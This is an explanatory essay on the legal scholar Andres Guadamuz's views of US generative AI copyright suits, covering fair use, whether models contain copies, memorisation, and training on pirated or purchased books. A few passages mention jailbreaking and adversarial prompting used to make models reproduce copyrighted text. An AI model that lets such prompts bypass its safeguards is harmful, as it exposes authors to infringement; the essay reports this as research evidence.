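# Andres Guadamuz on US generative AI lawsuits and fair use

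## Guadamuz, fair use and the five lawsuits

Generative AI models, which write text or draw pictures on request, learn from enormous collections of existing work, much of it under copyright. Copyright gives an author several exclusive rights, including the right to make copies. In the United States, authors, artists and publishers have brought dozens of lawsuits over the copying of their work, and the AI companies' main defence is fair use, a rule of US law that allows some copying without permission. Five of the suits raise most of the questions that the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz has written about: whether a trained model contains copies of the works, whether training counts as a new kind of use, whether it matters that the copies came from pirate sites, and what sort of harm to authors the law recognises.

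Guadamuz is a Reader in Intellectual Property Law at the University of Sussex, a senior British academic post, edits the *Journal of World Intellectual Property*, and writes TechnoLlama, a blog on technology law. The publication list on the blog goes back to a 2000 article on data protection in Latin America and includes two books, one on internet regulation and one on open source software. The most relevant article is "A Scanner Darkly", published in *GRUR International* in 2024. It deals mainly with UK law and uses EU law and a few US cases for comparison. Its hypothesis is that existing copyright exceptions may cover most AI training, while the legality of a model's output depends on the facts of each case. In a mid-2025 TechnoLlama post, Guadamuz claims to be "famously a minimalist", meaning someone who wants narrower copyright than the creative industries generally want.

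The remark comes in a story about a lecture Guadamuz gave to a full house from the copyright industry at the London Book Fair a couple of years earlier. Guadamuz told them they had been "asleep at the wheel" and should start negotiating at once, because the models already existed and would go on existing even if every generative AI company vanished the next day. In the 2025 post, Guadamuz repeats that assessment and adds that copyright is the wrong tool for problems such as corporate greed and the funding of the arts. Guadamuz would rather see grants for creators, or heavy taxes on the big technology companies with the proceeds going to creators. The prediction that lawsuits cannot make the models disappear could be right even if every company lost in court, so it is not a claim that training is lawful. Guadamuz is more guarded on the legal question, and accepts in the same post that there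 "may still be an infringement".

### One book, from collection to answer

Guadamuz starts his legal analysis by separating two phases, which another mid-2025 post on TechnoLlama describes. The input phase covers gathering data and training a model on it, while the output phase covers what the trained model produces in response to prompts.

The company first obtains the novel as a digital file, perhaps from a website, a scan of a printed copy, or a shadow library (an online collection of books copied without permission), and stores it with many others. This is literally a copy. Guadamuz accepts that training always requires a copy at some stage, and writes that this copy "acts as the original sin of all AI".

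Next, software removes duplicates, errors and irrelevant material from the collection and converts the rest into a form suited to computation. For a language model, that means splitting the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and giving each one a number. Guadamuz argues that works are no longer recognisable after this processing, which makes a claim about any individual work harder to bring. His argument seems weaker than it looks, because a tokenised novel keeps its words in order and a short program can turn the numbers back into the text. The converted file is better described as a second copy.

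Software then trains the model by showing it a stretch of the novel and having it predict the next token. A "loss function" measures how wrong the prediction was. Suppose the sentence is "she locked the door and threw away the key", and the model, having seen everything but the last word, gives "key" a probability of 2 per cent. A common loss function takes the negative logarithm of that probability, about 3.9. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, called weights, to lower the loss. If the probability of "key" rises to 50 per cent, the loss falls to about 0.7. The process repeats across the whole dataset, so the novel's contribution to the finished weights is usually tiny. Guadamuz notes that the TechnoLlama blog is itself in the training data and describes its individual value there as minuscule.

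Training produces a set of weights that capture statistical patterns. Guadamuz writes, "Models do not keep copies of the training data once trained." This is the most contested claim in the account, and the Andersen and New York Times cases are both relevant to it.

The output phase begins when a user types a question. If the user asks for the plot of the novel, the model writes a summary, which Guadamuz compares to looking up *The Hobbit* on Wikipedia. If the user asks for the opening chapter, the model might not reproduce the author's words, either because it has not memorised them (stored them in a form it can reproduce) or because the company has added a filter that blocks the answer. Guadamuz sees a potential infringement at this stage only if the answer reproduces a substantial part of the book without authorisation.

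The novel is certainly copied when it is collected and again when it is converted. Whether the weights contain a copy is disputed, and the answer may contain one. The legal questions differ between the input and output phases. In the input phase, the company does the copying itself, and the argument is about whether it had a good enough reason. In the output phase, a user has asked for the infringing text or picture, so a court may have to decide when a company is responsible for what its customers do with its product, and whether it took sufficient steps to prevent foreseeable infringement.

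Most of the early suits challenged the input phase, largely because few plaintiffs could show a model reproducing their work. Guadamuz expected that to change as models improved, and thought the output cases might be "more decisive" in the long run. Guadamuz (2025) developed the post into a textbook chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*. In the abstract, he keeps to that view and adds that no jurisdiction has yet settled the matter.

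### The four factors

In the United States, whether a company had a good enough reason to copy depends mostly on fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives judges four factors to weigh but no formula for combining them.

1. **Purpose and character of the use.** The judge asks why the copier copied, whether the use is commercial, and whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. A critic who quotes a novel in order to review it has a new purpose. A rival publisher who reprints the novel has none.
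2. **Nature of the work.** Imaginative work gets stronger protection than factual work. Copying from a repair manual is easier to defend than copying a poem.
3. **Amount taken.** Two lines from a long biography count for less than the one chapter that everybody bought it to read.
4. **Effect on the market.** The judge asks whether the copying damages the market for the original or its value. A school that photocopies a workbook for every pupil costs the publisher sales. A harsh review may cost sales too, but it does so by criticism, and nobody reads it as a replacement for the book.

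Purpose and market effect decide most fair use cases. In disputes over AI training, this is partly because developers usually copy whole works, so the amount taken differs little from case to case. Judges also measure the amount against the purpose, and a good enough purpose can justify copying everything. The nature of the work rarely outweighs the other factors. At the appeal hearing in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, the judges asked what Ross had copied, why, and whether its product served a different purpose or competed with the original, according to Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training*.

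Purpose and market effect also influence each other. A copier with the same purpose as the author tends to sell to the same customers. In the appeal court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) links the two, writing that Ross meant to compete directly and used the material for "a highly similar purpose". In Kadrey v. Meta, by contrast, the judge found Meta's use highly transformative and concluded that the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks filings in AI copyright cases.

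### Where the five cases stand

| Case | Trial court | Filed | Type of work | Main claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen v. Stability AI | Northern California | January 2023 | Artists' images | Copying images to build image generators | Awaiting a September 2027 hearing |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | Southern New York | December 2023 | News articles | Copying articles to build ChatGPT | Awaiting a fair use ruling |
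| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | Delaware | 2020 | Summaries of legal rulings | Copying summaries to train a legal search tool | Ross lost its appeal |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Northern California | 2024 | Books | Using pirated books to train Claude | $1.5 billion settlement approved |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Northern California | 2023 | Books | Copying books to train Llama | Meta won on training; file-sharing claim open |

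Guadamuz predicted in 2025 that the US lawsuits would go on "for years and years", and Andersen fits the prediction best. The artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, which are all involved with image generators. In September 2026 Judge William Orrick gave the artists about three more months to prepare, the second such extension that year, and moved the main hearing to 29 September 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026). By then the case will be more than four and a half years old, and it still has no trial date.

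The New York Times case is closer to a decision. It is one of about a dozen similar suits that were combined in Manhattan in April 2025 under Judge Sidney Stein. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can give when the material facts are not in dispute. On 6 November Stein allowed 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The US government filed on OpenAI's side. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, backed neither party and made a distinction similar to Guadamuz's. It argued that training the models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers likely was not, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

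Ross differs from the other cases because its product was not generative AI. Ross built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, and trained it on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw database. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

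In Bartz, Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The company then settled, and a different judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The second judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

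Meta's victory in Kadrey did not end that case. Judge Vince Chhabria's June 2025 ruling covered only training. Van der Sar explains in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense* that it left open the claim that Meta also uploaded pirated books to other users while downloading them through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. The two sides were still fighting over evidence on 19 October 2026, when a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who had decided to download or torrent the shadow libraries (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*, 2026). Nine days later Chhabria took over three more suits by authors against Meta (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta*, 2026).

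### What the rulings bind

Orrick, Stein, Alsup and Chhabria are district judges, who preside over trial courts in the federal system. A district judge's ruling binds the parties to the case. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow it, even in the same courthouse. Alsup and Chhabria sat in the same district and ruled in the same summer, but Orrick does not have to follow either ruling when he decides Andersen.

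Appeal rulings reach further, because each regional court of appeals covers a group of states and its published opinions bind every federal trial judge there. The Third Circuit covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Its opinion in Ross therefore does not bind Stein, whose rulings are appealed to the Second Circuit, or the California judges, whose rulings are appealed to the Ninth. If the appeals courts disagree, only the Supreme Court or Congress can impose one rule on the whole country.

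An appeal normally waits until a case is over. Ross reached the Third Circuit early through an interlocutory appeal, in which the trial judge certifies particular legal questions and the appeal court agrees to take them. The questions were whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors in Kadrey have asked Chhabria for permission to take a similar appeal on the training ruling to the Ninth Circuit, citing the divergent decisions so far. Appeal judges review a summary judgment afresh, without deferring to the trial judge's view of the law. A reversal could revive the authors' main claim. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Chhabria, his conclusion would bind federal trial courts across nine western states, including Orrick's. In Bartz, the settlement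 leaves Alsup's reasoning on fair use unreviewed.

Even inside the Third Circuit, a judge with a chatbot case could decide that Ross does not control it, since the court noted in its opinion that Ross's tool created no new expression. Interest groups already disagree about how far the ruling extends. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which filed a brief against OpenAI in New York, argues that the ruling should worry companies defending generative AI cases. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, which filed on OpenAI's side, calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

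## Do trained models contain copies of the works?

Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz based their January 2023 lawsuit, Andersen v. Stability AI, on the claim that trained models contain copies of the works used to train them. The three artists sued the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, along with the art site DeviantArt. Guadamuz replied the same month in a post on TechnoLlama that quotes the main steps of their complaint.

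The artists alleged that the companies had copied billions of images from the web and that Stable Diffusion still held them "as compressed copies". They called the software a collage tool, alleging that it makes every new picture entirely out of these stored images. They concluded that every picture it produces is a derivative work, which is based on an earlier work and needs its owner's permission. This theory did not require them to show an output that resembled one of their own pictures, and they did not show one. Guadamuz noted that anyone with an image among the five billion in the training data could sue on the same grounds, and joked about joining in because he has quite a few there himself.

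### Latent space and "homeopathy copyright"

Guadamuz objected mainly to the first step. Stable Diffusion learns from pictures paired with captions. Software shrinks each picture to a small grid of numbers and adds random noise, and training adjusts the model's weights until they predict that noise well. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's words. Engineers call the space of possible grids latent space, and similar pictures lie close together in it. Guadamuz compares it to a room with the cat pictures in one place and the dog pictures in another, and writes that the model has a representation of cats and does not need to copy every cat picture. The comparison is slightly misleading because only the weights remain after training, not the pictures.

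Guadamuz wrote that a model that kept its training data would be "an unwieldy behemoth of unfathomable size". The High Court in London later accepted expert evidence to that effect in Getty Images v. Stability AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the figures in *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) as about 220 terabytes of training images and 3.44 gigabytes of weights. Divided among five billion images, the weights come to less than one byte per image, too little to store a single letter of plain text.

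The arithmetic rules out a model that stores every training picture, but not one that stores a few thousand. The average space per picture doesn't show how unevenly training uses that space, and a picture that appears thousands of times in the data can leave a much stronger trace in the model than one that appears once.

The collage label fails if the first step fails, since there would be nothing to cut and paste. Guadamuz called the last step "homeopathy copyright", because the faintest trace of a work in the training data would make every output infringing. His objection to that step is probably his best point in US law, and it doesn't depend on the technology. An infringing derivative has to take protected expression from the original, so even a program with a complete library of stolen pictures could produce a new picture that infringed nobody's copyright.

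Guadamuz expected the storage claim to "fall easily" once experts testified. He thought the case would probably settle. If it didn't, he thought it could last for years because the loser would appeal. He wrote that he did not know who would win.

### What Judge Orrick decided

In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' claims, their lawyer Matthew Butterick writes in *The end of the beginning*. These included the claim that all outputs are infringing derivatives, which the judge allowed the artists to rewrite, according to Ball, Lalla and colleagues in *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*. The artists filed again a month later, joined by seven others, and added Runway AI as a defendant.

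In August 2024 Orrick allowed all the copyright infringement claims in the amended complaint to proceed, including two about the model itself. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, describes these as a "model theory", in which the product is itself an infringing copy because it embodies the artists' works in altered form, and a "distribution theory", in which supplying the product amounts to supplying the works. Orrick found both plausible, but said they depended on whether the works were present in the systems in some form, a question he would return to at summary judgment. Judges at this early stage assume that the alleged facts are true, so Orrick did not decide whether Stable Diffusion contains the artists' works.

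Guadamuz was therefore right about the homeopathy theory in its original form, but the storage claim has lasted longer than he expected. In November 2025 he wrote that judges had "quickly shut down" early arguments that treated models as storage. That description fits Orrick's first order but leaves out the second. The court has also not yet heard from the experts, partly because the artists keep needing more time. *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit* (2026), from the case-tracking site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that in early 2026 Orrick granted most of Andersen's request for a delay and moved the summary judgment hearing from November 2026 to February 2027. PayAuthors reports that a later extension moved it to September 2027. After years of litigation, the case has neither settled nor reached the appeals stage.

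### Memorisation

Orrick's open question is largely about memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, complain that courts, parties and scholars mean different things by the word and so talk past one another. The Copyright Act defines a copy broadly, as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with the help of a machine. Some of the confusion comes from picturing a copy more narrowly, as something a person could find by opening the file. A music file consists of numbers, as a model's weights do, and people need a player to hear the song. But the file plays the same song every time, while a model may output a passage only in response to certain prompts, and then only sometimes.

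If a model's weights are a copy of a work, a company that publishes them is distributing that work, and a filter on its own chatbot is no defence. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of all models trained on its content, but Guadamuz doubted that this demand would succeed.

Guadamuz gave his fullest answer in November 2025, in TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization*. He argues that memorisation is rare, especially for text, and mostly affects material repeated often in the training data, such as viral images and famous poems. Developers can reduce it by removing duplicates. He cites work by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that found memorisation in under 1 per cent of cases, often only after deliberate "attacks" on the model. He also cites a study of books by Cooper and colleagues, which on his reading found very little memorisation apart from outliers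 in one model, including *Harry Potter* and *1984*.

Those outliers matter more than Guadamuz allows, because a low average doesn't help a developer if the plaintiff owns one of them. Their rarity does undermine any presumption that a model has memorised a particular work, and probably also a class action in which thousands of artists try to prove memorisation together. Guadamuz reaches a similar conclusion. He writes that authors have an exclusive right over reproduction but not memorisation, so a claimant has to prove from the model's output that it can reproduce a specific work.

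Researchers at Stanford and Yale have since found more exceptions. According to a news report reposted as aggregoctt's *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*, they used jailbreaking, or prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that this takes more effort than buying the book and that its model does not store copies. The first point is a good argument about lost sales, but it doesn't explain where the text came from.

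Guadamuz's wording on whether models contain copies has changed less than it might seem. In August 2024 he wrote on TechnoLlama that it "may not matter" whether a model keeps copies, because if it can make a substantial reproduction, "it may still be considered to be a copy". The second "it" probably means the output, since he is discussing how exact a reproduction must be and assumes throughout that the model has no copies inside. If "it" meant the model, the passage would contradict his mid-2025 statement that trained models keep no copies. In March 2026, in TechnoLlama's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright*, he still wrote that a model "does not contain any copies as such".

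Guadamuz has changed his view of how much it matters whether models contain copies, as his responses to two German rulings show. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, finding that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics. Guadamuz hoped the decision would come to be seen as an outlier and preferred the London ruling in Getty. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* warns against treating the two rulings as opposites, because GEMA had demonstrated that the model could reproduce specific works, while the Getty court was considering what kind of object a model is. The OpenAI case is under appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

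Then in July 2026 the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno over six songs. It held that the works remained in the model's parameters, and that it didn't matter whether these were actual copies as long as the model could produce something substantially similar. In TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno*, Guadamuz called the less controversial parts "a pretty good ruling". He now writes that if a model can substantially reproduce a work, it doesn't matter whether it does so from stored copies or through memorisation. On this point he now objects only to the evidence, because GEMA had prompted Suno with the songs' titles and complete lyrics. He wants courts to be suspicious of such "adversarial prompting" and look at how the public uses the product.

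### The New York Times's evidence

Unlike the artists, The New York Times had examples of copying. Its complaint of December 2023 included 100 in which ChatGPT produced passages from its articles almost word for word. In *Let them fight!*, published on TechnoLlama in January 2024, Guadamuz called the case the strongest so far because of these examples, but gave two reasons to doubt that they would decide it.

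Guadamuz suggested that the model had memorised only popular articles that other sites had copied, so the text might not have come from the Times. This argument seems weak because an article taken from somebody else's blog is still the Times's article, although the repetition does help explain why the model memorised it. He also suggested that the prompts might have included links to the articles. A reader objected in the comments that the links in the exhibit were there for the court's convenience and were not part of the prompts. Guadamuz replied that the exhibit did not include the prompt, and that feeding in a link would change things.

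OpenAI made a broader version of the second objection. In February 2024 it told the court that the Times had manipulated its prompts to force the model to repeat articles, and it repeats the charge in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The Times did put some effort into its prompts. GZERO's *Is ChatGPT stealing from The New York Times?* describes how the newspaper asked for a story one paragraph at a time, and reports that ChatGPT refused when GZERO's journalists later tried the same method. In mid-2025 Guadamuz wrote, without naming a case, that the few early examples of copied output had turned out to be "heavily prompted by the copyright holders". In the Suno post a year later, he cited the first New York Times complaint as an example of adversarial prompting.

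The manipulation argument bears on the harm to the Times and on OpenAI's responsibility, because it suggests that ordinary readers were not using ChatGPT to get free articles. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the model contains copies. A prompt that contains only the opening of an article doesn't supply the rest, so if the model continues it word for word without fetching the page from the web, the words must have come from the weights.

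NPR reported in March 2025, in a headline reposted by Currier, that Judge Stein would let the case go forward. On 4 April he issued an opinion that, according to OpenAI, dismissed several claims and left fair use as the main issue. He did not have to decide at that point whether GPT models contain articles. He dismissed further claims in August 2026.

By then there was much more evidence. Stein had upheld an order making OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* reported the results of searching them and of several experiments. All the figures below are OpenAI's, including those for the publishers' experts.

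| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's search of real chats | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
| OpenAI's ordinary prompts | 710 articles, over 68,000 answers | None reproduced |
| OpenAI's adversarial prompts | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Publishers' forced tests | Over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Parts of under 2.6% of articles, averaging under 4.4% of each |

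The search of real chats is good evidence that people rarely use ChatGPT to read old news. But most conversations have nothing to do with the news, so 24 in 20 million (0.00012 per cent) shows little about what happens when somebody asks for an article. Filters also lower the count without changing the weights. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

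The forced tests reveal more about the weights, and their results favour OpenAI but do not clear it. Taken at face value, they suggest that its models have memorised small pieces of a small share of the articles. A small share of a large archive can still be a lot of articles; 2 per cent of a million, for example, is 20,000. An average of under 4.4 per cent could also include a few articles that were reproduced almost in full. In an independent study, *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) found OpenAI's models less prone to reproduce memorised news articles than models from Meta, Mistral and Anthropic.

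The publishers instead point to the 10.8 million articles they say OpenAI took, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. That figure counts copying in the input phase, while OpenAI's 24 passages are from the output phase, so both figures could be correct. Guadamuz predicted in January 2024 that the court would probably decide the two phases separately, and thought that either could be fair use while the other infringed. The US government now urges the same separation, according to Lowenstein's *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation*.

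### A picture of Mario

Whether outputs infringe is a more pressing question for images than for text, because copyright can protect a character as well as a particular drawing. An AI-generated image of Mario on a surfboard may infringe Nintendo's rights even if it copies no existing picture, and Nintendo would not need to prove that the model contains copies of its works.

The harder question is who infringed. In the August 2024 post, Guadamuz typed "Pikachu and an Italian plumber having a beer" and got both Pikachu and Mario, though he hadn't named Mario. He thinks the user, in this case himself, would be the direct infringer, and the company would at most be liable for helping. Two well-known Supreme Court decisions address that kind of liability. In 1984 the Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders, because they had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that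 the file-sharing company Grokster could be liable because it had encouraged its users to infringe. Guadamuz expects courts to ask how good a company's filters are and whether it promoted infringing uses. He also thought Suno had a reasonable argument that its users were responsible for what they made, though the Munich court rejected it.

In the same post, Guadamuz predicted that Disney would "never" sue an AI company. He reasoned that fans had put most of the character images online, that many outputs would count as parody, that litigation is slow and expensive, and that the studios wanted to use the technology themselves. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney ten months later. In TechnoLlama's *Disney and Universal sue Midjourney for copyright infringement*, he called the outputs "smoking guns" and expected Disney to win, partly on the merits and partly because it could afford far more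 lawyers. He wrote that fair use would be hard to claim because that defence applies mostly to inputs. He disputed the studios' allegation that the model "stores" their images but conceded that this might make no difference. He thought Midjourney's best hope was the video recorder argument, and added that he had seldom seen the characters on the site in his years as a paying customer.

Mark Lemley, a lawyer who represents Stability AI, partly agrees. He told Miller (2025), in *Hollywood studios join copyright battles against GenAI by suing Midjourney*, that cartoon characters are "the toughest problem for AI companies", but called the problem specific and isolated.

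Guadamuz expects output cases to be more decisive than training cases because the public can see copied outputs, and because a company liable for them might have to change how it trains and releases its models. This is plausible if US courts keep treating training as fair use, since outputs would then be the main claim left. But losing a training case may force a company to start again, while a company that loses an output case over Mario can respond by blocking Mario. Output cases are also harder to bring in bulk. As Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* points out, each output differs from the original in its own way, so plaintiffs will probably have to argue over them one at a time. By November 2025, Guadamuz was more cautious and expected few output cases in the near future "unless you're Disney". Disney's suit was still on the map of US cases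 that ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) published on 31 August 2026.

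## Transformative use and pirated training data

Training a model requires copying works, whatever the finished model contains, and US companies usually defend that copying as transformative, or done for a new purpose. Almost any purpose can seem new if it is described narrowly enough, so the other side can respond by describing it more broadly. The Supreme Court tightened the test in 2023, in a dispute over a magazine's use of an Andy Warhol portrait based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. It held that if the copy and the original have the same or a highly similar purpose, and the copying is commercial, the first fair use factor will probably count against the copier. Two trial judges ruled on AI training in 2025 with that decision as precedent and reached opposite results.

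### A rival to Westlaw

Ross needed to teach its search engine which passages from court opinions answer which legal questions. It hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". As Montgomery-Reeves recounts in the appeal opinion, the writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The passages they graded "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

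The trial judge was Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily in a lower court. In 2023 he largely refused to decide the case without a trial because the parties disputed the facts, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. He changed his mind in February 2025, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit calls "an abrupt shift". He found that Ross's use was commercial and, following the Warhol decision, not transformative, because Ross used the headnotes to build a legal research tool that competed with Westlaw.

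Ross replied that it had copied the headnotes only at an intermediate stage and never showed them to users. Courts had excused that kind of copying before. In the 1990s, a court let a games company copy Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. Bibas distinguished those cases because the copiers had needed to copy computer code to reach the unprotected ideas underneath, and Ross had no such need. He thought the nature of the headnotes and the amount taken favoured Ross, but gave more weight to purpose and market harm. He also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) expected that part of the ruling to influence later courts.

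The Third Circuit took much the same view in September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" but called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). It hurt Ross's case that it had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and that some law firms had switched. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search function, which made it hard for Ross to argue that training a legal search tool was a new purpose for them.

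Authors Alliance objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express the idea. The objection is somewhat persuasive for headnotes, because Thomson Reuters told its editors to generally follow the language of the judicial opinions they summarized. If the objection succeeded, Ross would have infringed nothing and would not need a fair use defense.

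The ruling's importance for chatbots is less clear. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) called Ross's technology "a decidedly niche application". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect the appeal court's reasoning to be tested almost immediately in other AI cases. Guadamuz's posts on purchased and pirated books discuss Bartz and do not mention Ross.

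### Training, scanning and keeping a library

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. In his June 2025 ruling, Judge Alsup decided separately whether each of Anthropic's uses was fair, rather than judging its conduct as a whole, so each side won in part.

Judge Alsup found that training Claude on the books was fair use and highly transformative, because the purpose was to build a model that writes new text. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave any user an infringing copy. Alsup assumed, as they claimed, that the trained models kept compressed copies of the books, and Anthropic still won on training. If other judges follow him, the dispute over whether models contain copies may matter less to training cases than Guadamuz and the artists in Andersen assumed.

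Scanning purchased books was also fair use, but for a different reason. Anthropic had hired Tom Turvey, an important figure in Google's book-scanning programme, and spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup reasoned that Anthropic was entitled to keep the books on paper and had merely changed their format to save space and make them searchable. Each scan replaced the print copy, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold the scans outside the company.

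Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. Before it started buying books, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies from shadow libraries, intending to keep them permanently whether or not it trained on them. Alsup saw nothing transformative in filling a library with books Anthropic could have bought, since each download replaced a purchase. Buying the same title later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. He also rejected the idea that a company could excuse a download by training on the book immediately and then deleting it.

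Ross can probably be partly reconciled with the first part of Bartz on the ground that Ross's product substituted for Westlaw, while Claude does not substitute for a novel. But Ross's users never saw a headnote or any machine-written text, while Claude's users can ask for a short story. Bibas defined the purpose by the market for the finished product, while Alsup looked at what the software was learning to do. A judge who applied Bibas's approach to a chatbot might well side with the developer against a novelist, but against the developer in a suit by a newspaper whose readers had started getting their news from the chatbot.

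### Does buying the book solve the problem?

Guadamuz had expected AI companies to start buying books and scanning them. In a July 2025 post on TechnoLlama, he discusses training AI on a legally bought copy of a work. "I think that this is fine", he writes, because training is not one of the author's exclusive rights. He argues that extracting information from a purchased work does not infringe, "otherwise reading a book would be actionable", and that most AI outputs are not publications or adaptations. On this view, the author has no claim without an unauthorised reproduction, unless the law changes to require permission for training.

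He is right that training is not among the rights the Copyright Act gives authors, which are to reproduce, adapt, distribute, perform and display their works. But reproduction is on the list, and someone who buys a novel owns the physical book, not the right to copy its text. The scan, the text file extracted from it and the cleaned version in the training set are all copies. Reading is a poor comparison for training because a reader makes none of them.

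Some of the copies made during training might be too brief to count as reproduction. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that a cable company did not copy programmes by holding them in a buffer for about a second. That reasoning could apply to data passing through a computer's memory, but not to a stored collection of scans. The Ninth Circuit has also taken a stricter view of copies in memory since 1993. Guadamuz wrote later in July 2025 that training always involves a copy at some stage. His condition that there be no unauthorised reproduction therefore fails unless an exception covers the copying.

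A company that buys its books still needs fair use, and Alsup decided the scanning question on that basis. Guadamuz reaches the same result, but his reasoning would make the defence unnecessary. The difference could matter a great deal to a company whose scans leaked or whose case came before a less sympathetic judge.

He is more careful in TechnoLlama's *Fahrenheit 451 or Rainbows End*, posted on 31 July 2026, where he writes that buying, scanning and destroying a book "can be fair use" in the United States, at least as part of mass digitisation for AI training. He notes that US law has no general exception for changing a work's format, and that scanning a book one owns would infringe copyright in the UK. Most of the legal discussion concerns the first sale doctrine, which lets the owner of a lawful copy resell it, lend it, give it away or destroy it.

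Guadamuz argues that scanning is consistent with the logic of first sale if the company destroys the paper original, because "no new copy has been created". This is doubtful, because in 2018 the Second Circuit rejected a similar argument from ReDigi, a marketplace for used music files whose software deleted the seller's file while sending it to the buyer. The court held that the transfer still made a new copy, which first sale did not cover. In September 2024 the same court ruled against the Internet Archive, which had acquired print books and lent out one digital copy for each. The technology writer Molly White complains that the publishers had shown no actual harm.

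Neither decision rules out Alsup's conclusion, because ReDigi sold its files and the Internet Archive lent its scans to the public, while Anthropic kept its scans private. They suggest that this privacy helped Anthropic's case more than destroying the books did. Google also won its fair use case over book scanning in 2015 without destroying the library books it had scanned. So the "legal incentive to destroy books" that Guadamuz finds in Bartz, and thinks should not exist, may be fairly weak. He himself notes that Alsup did not require destruction.

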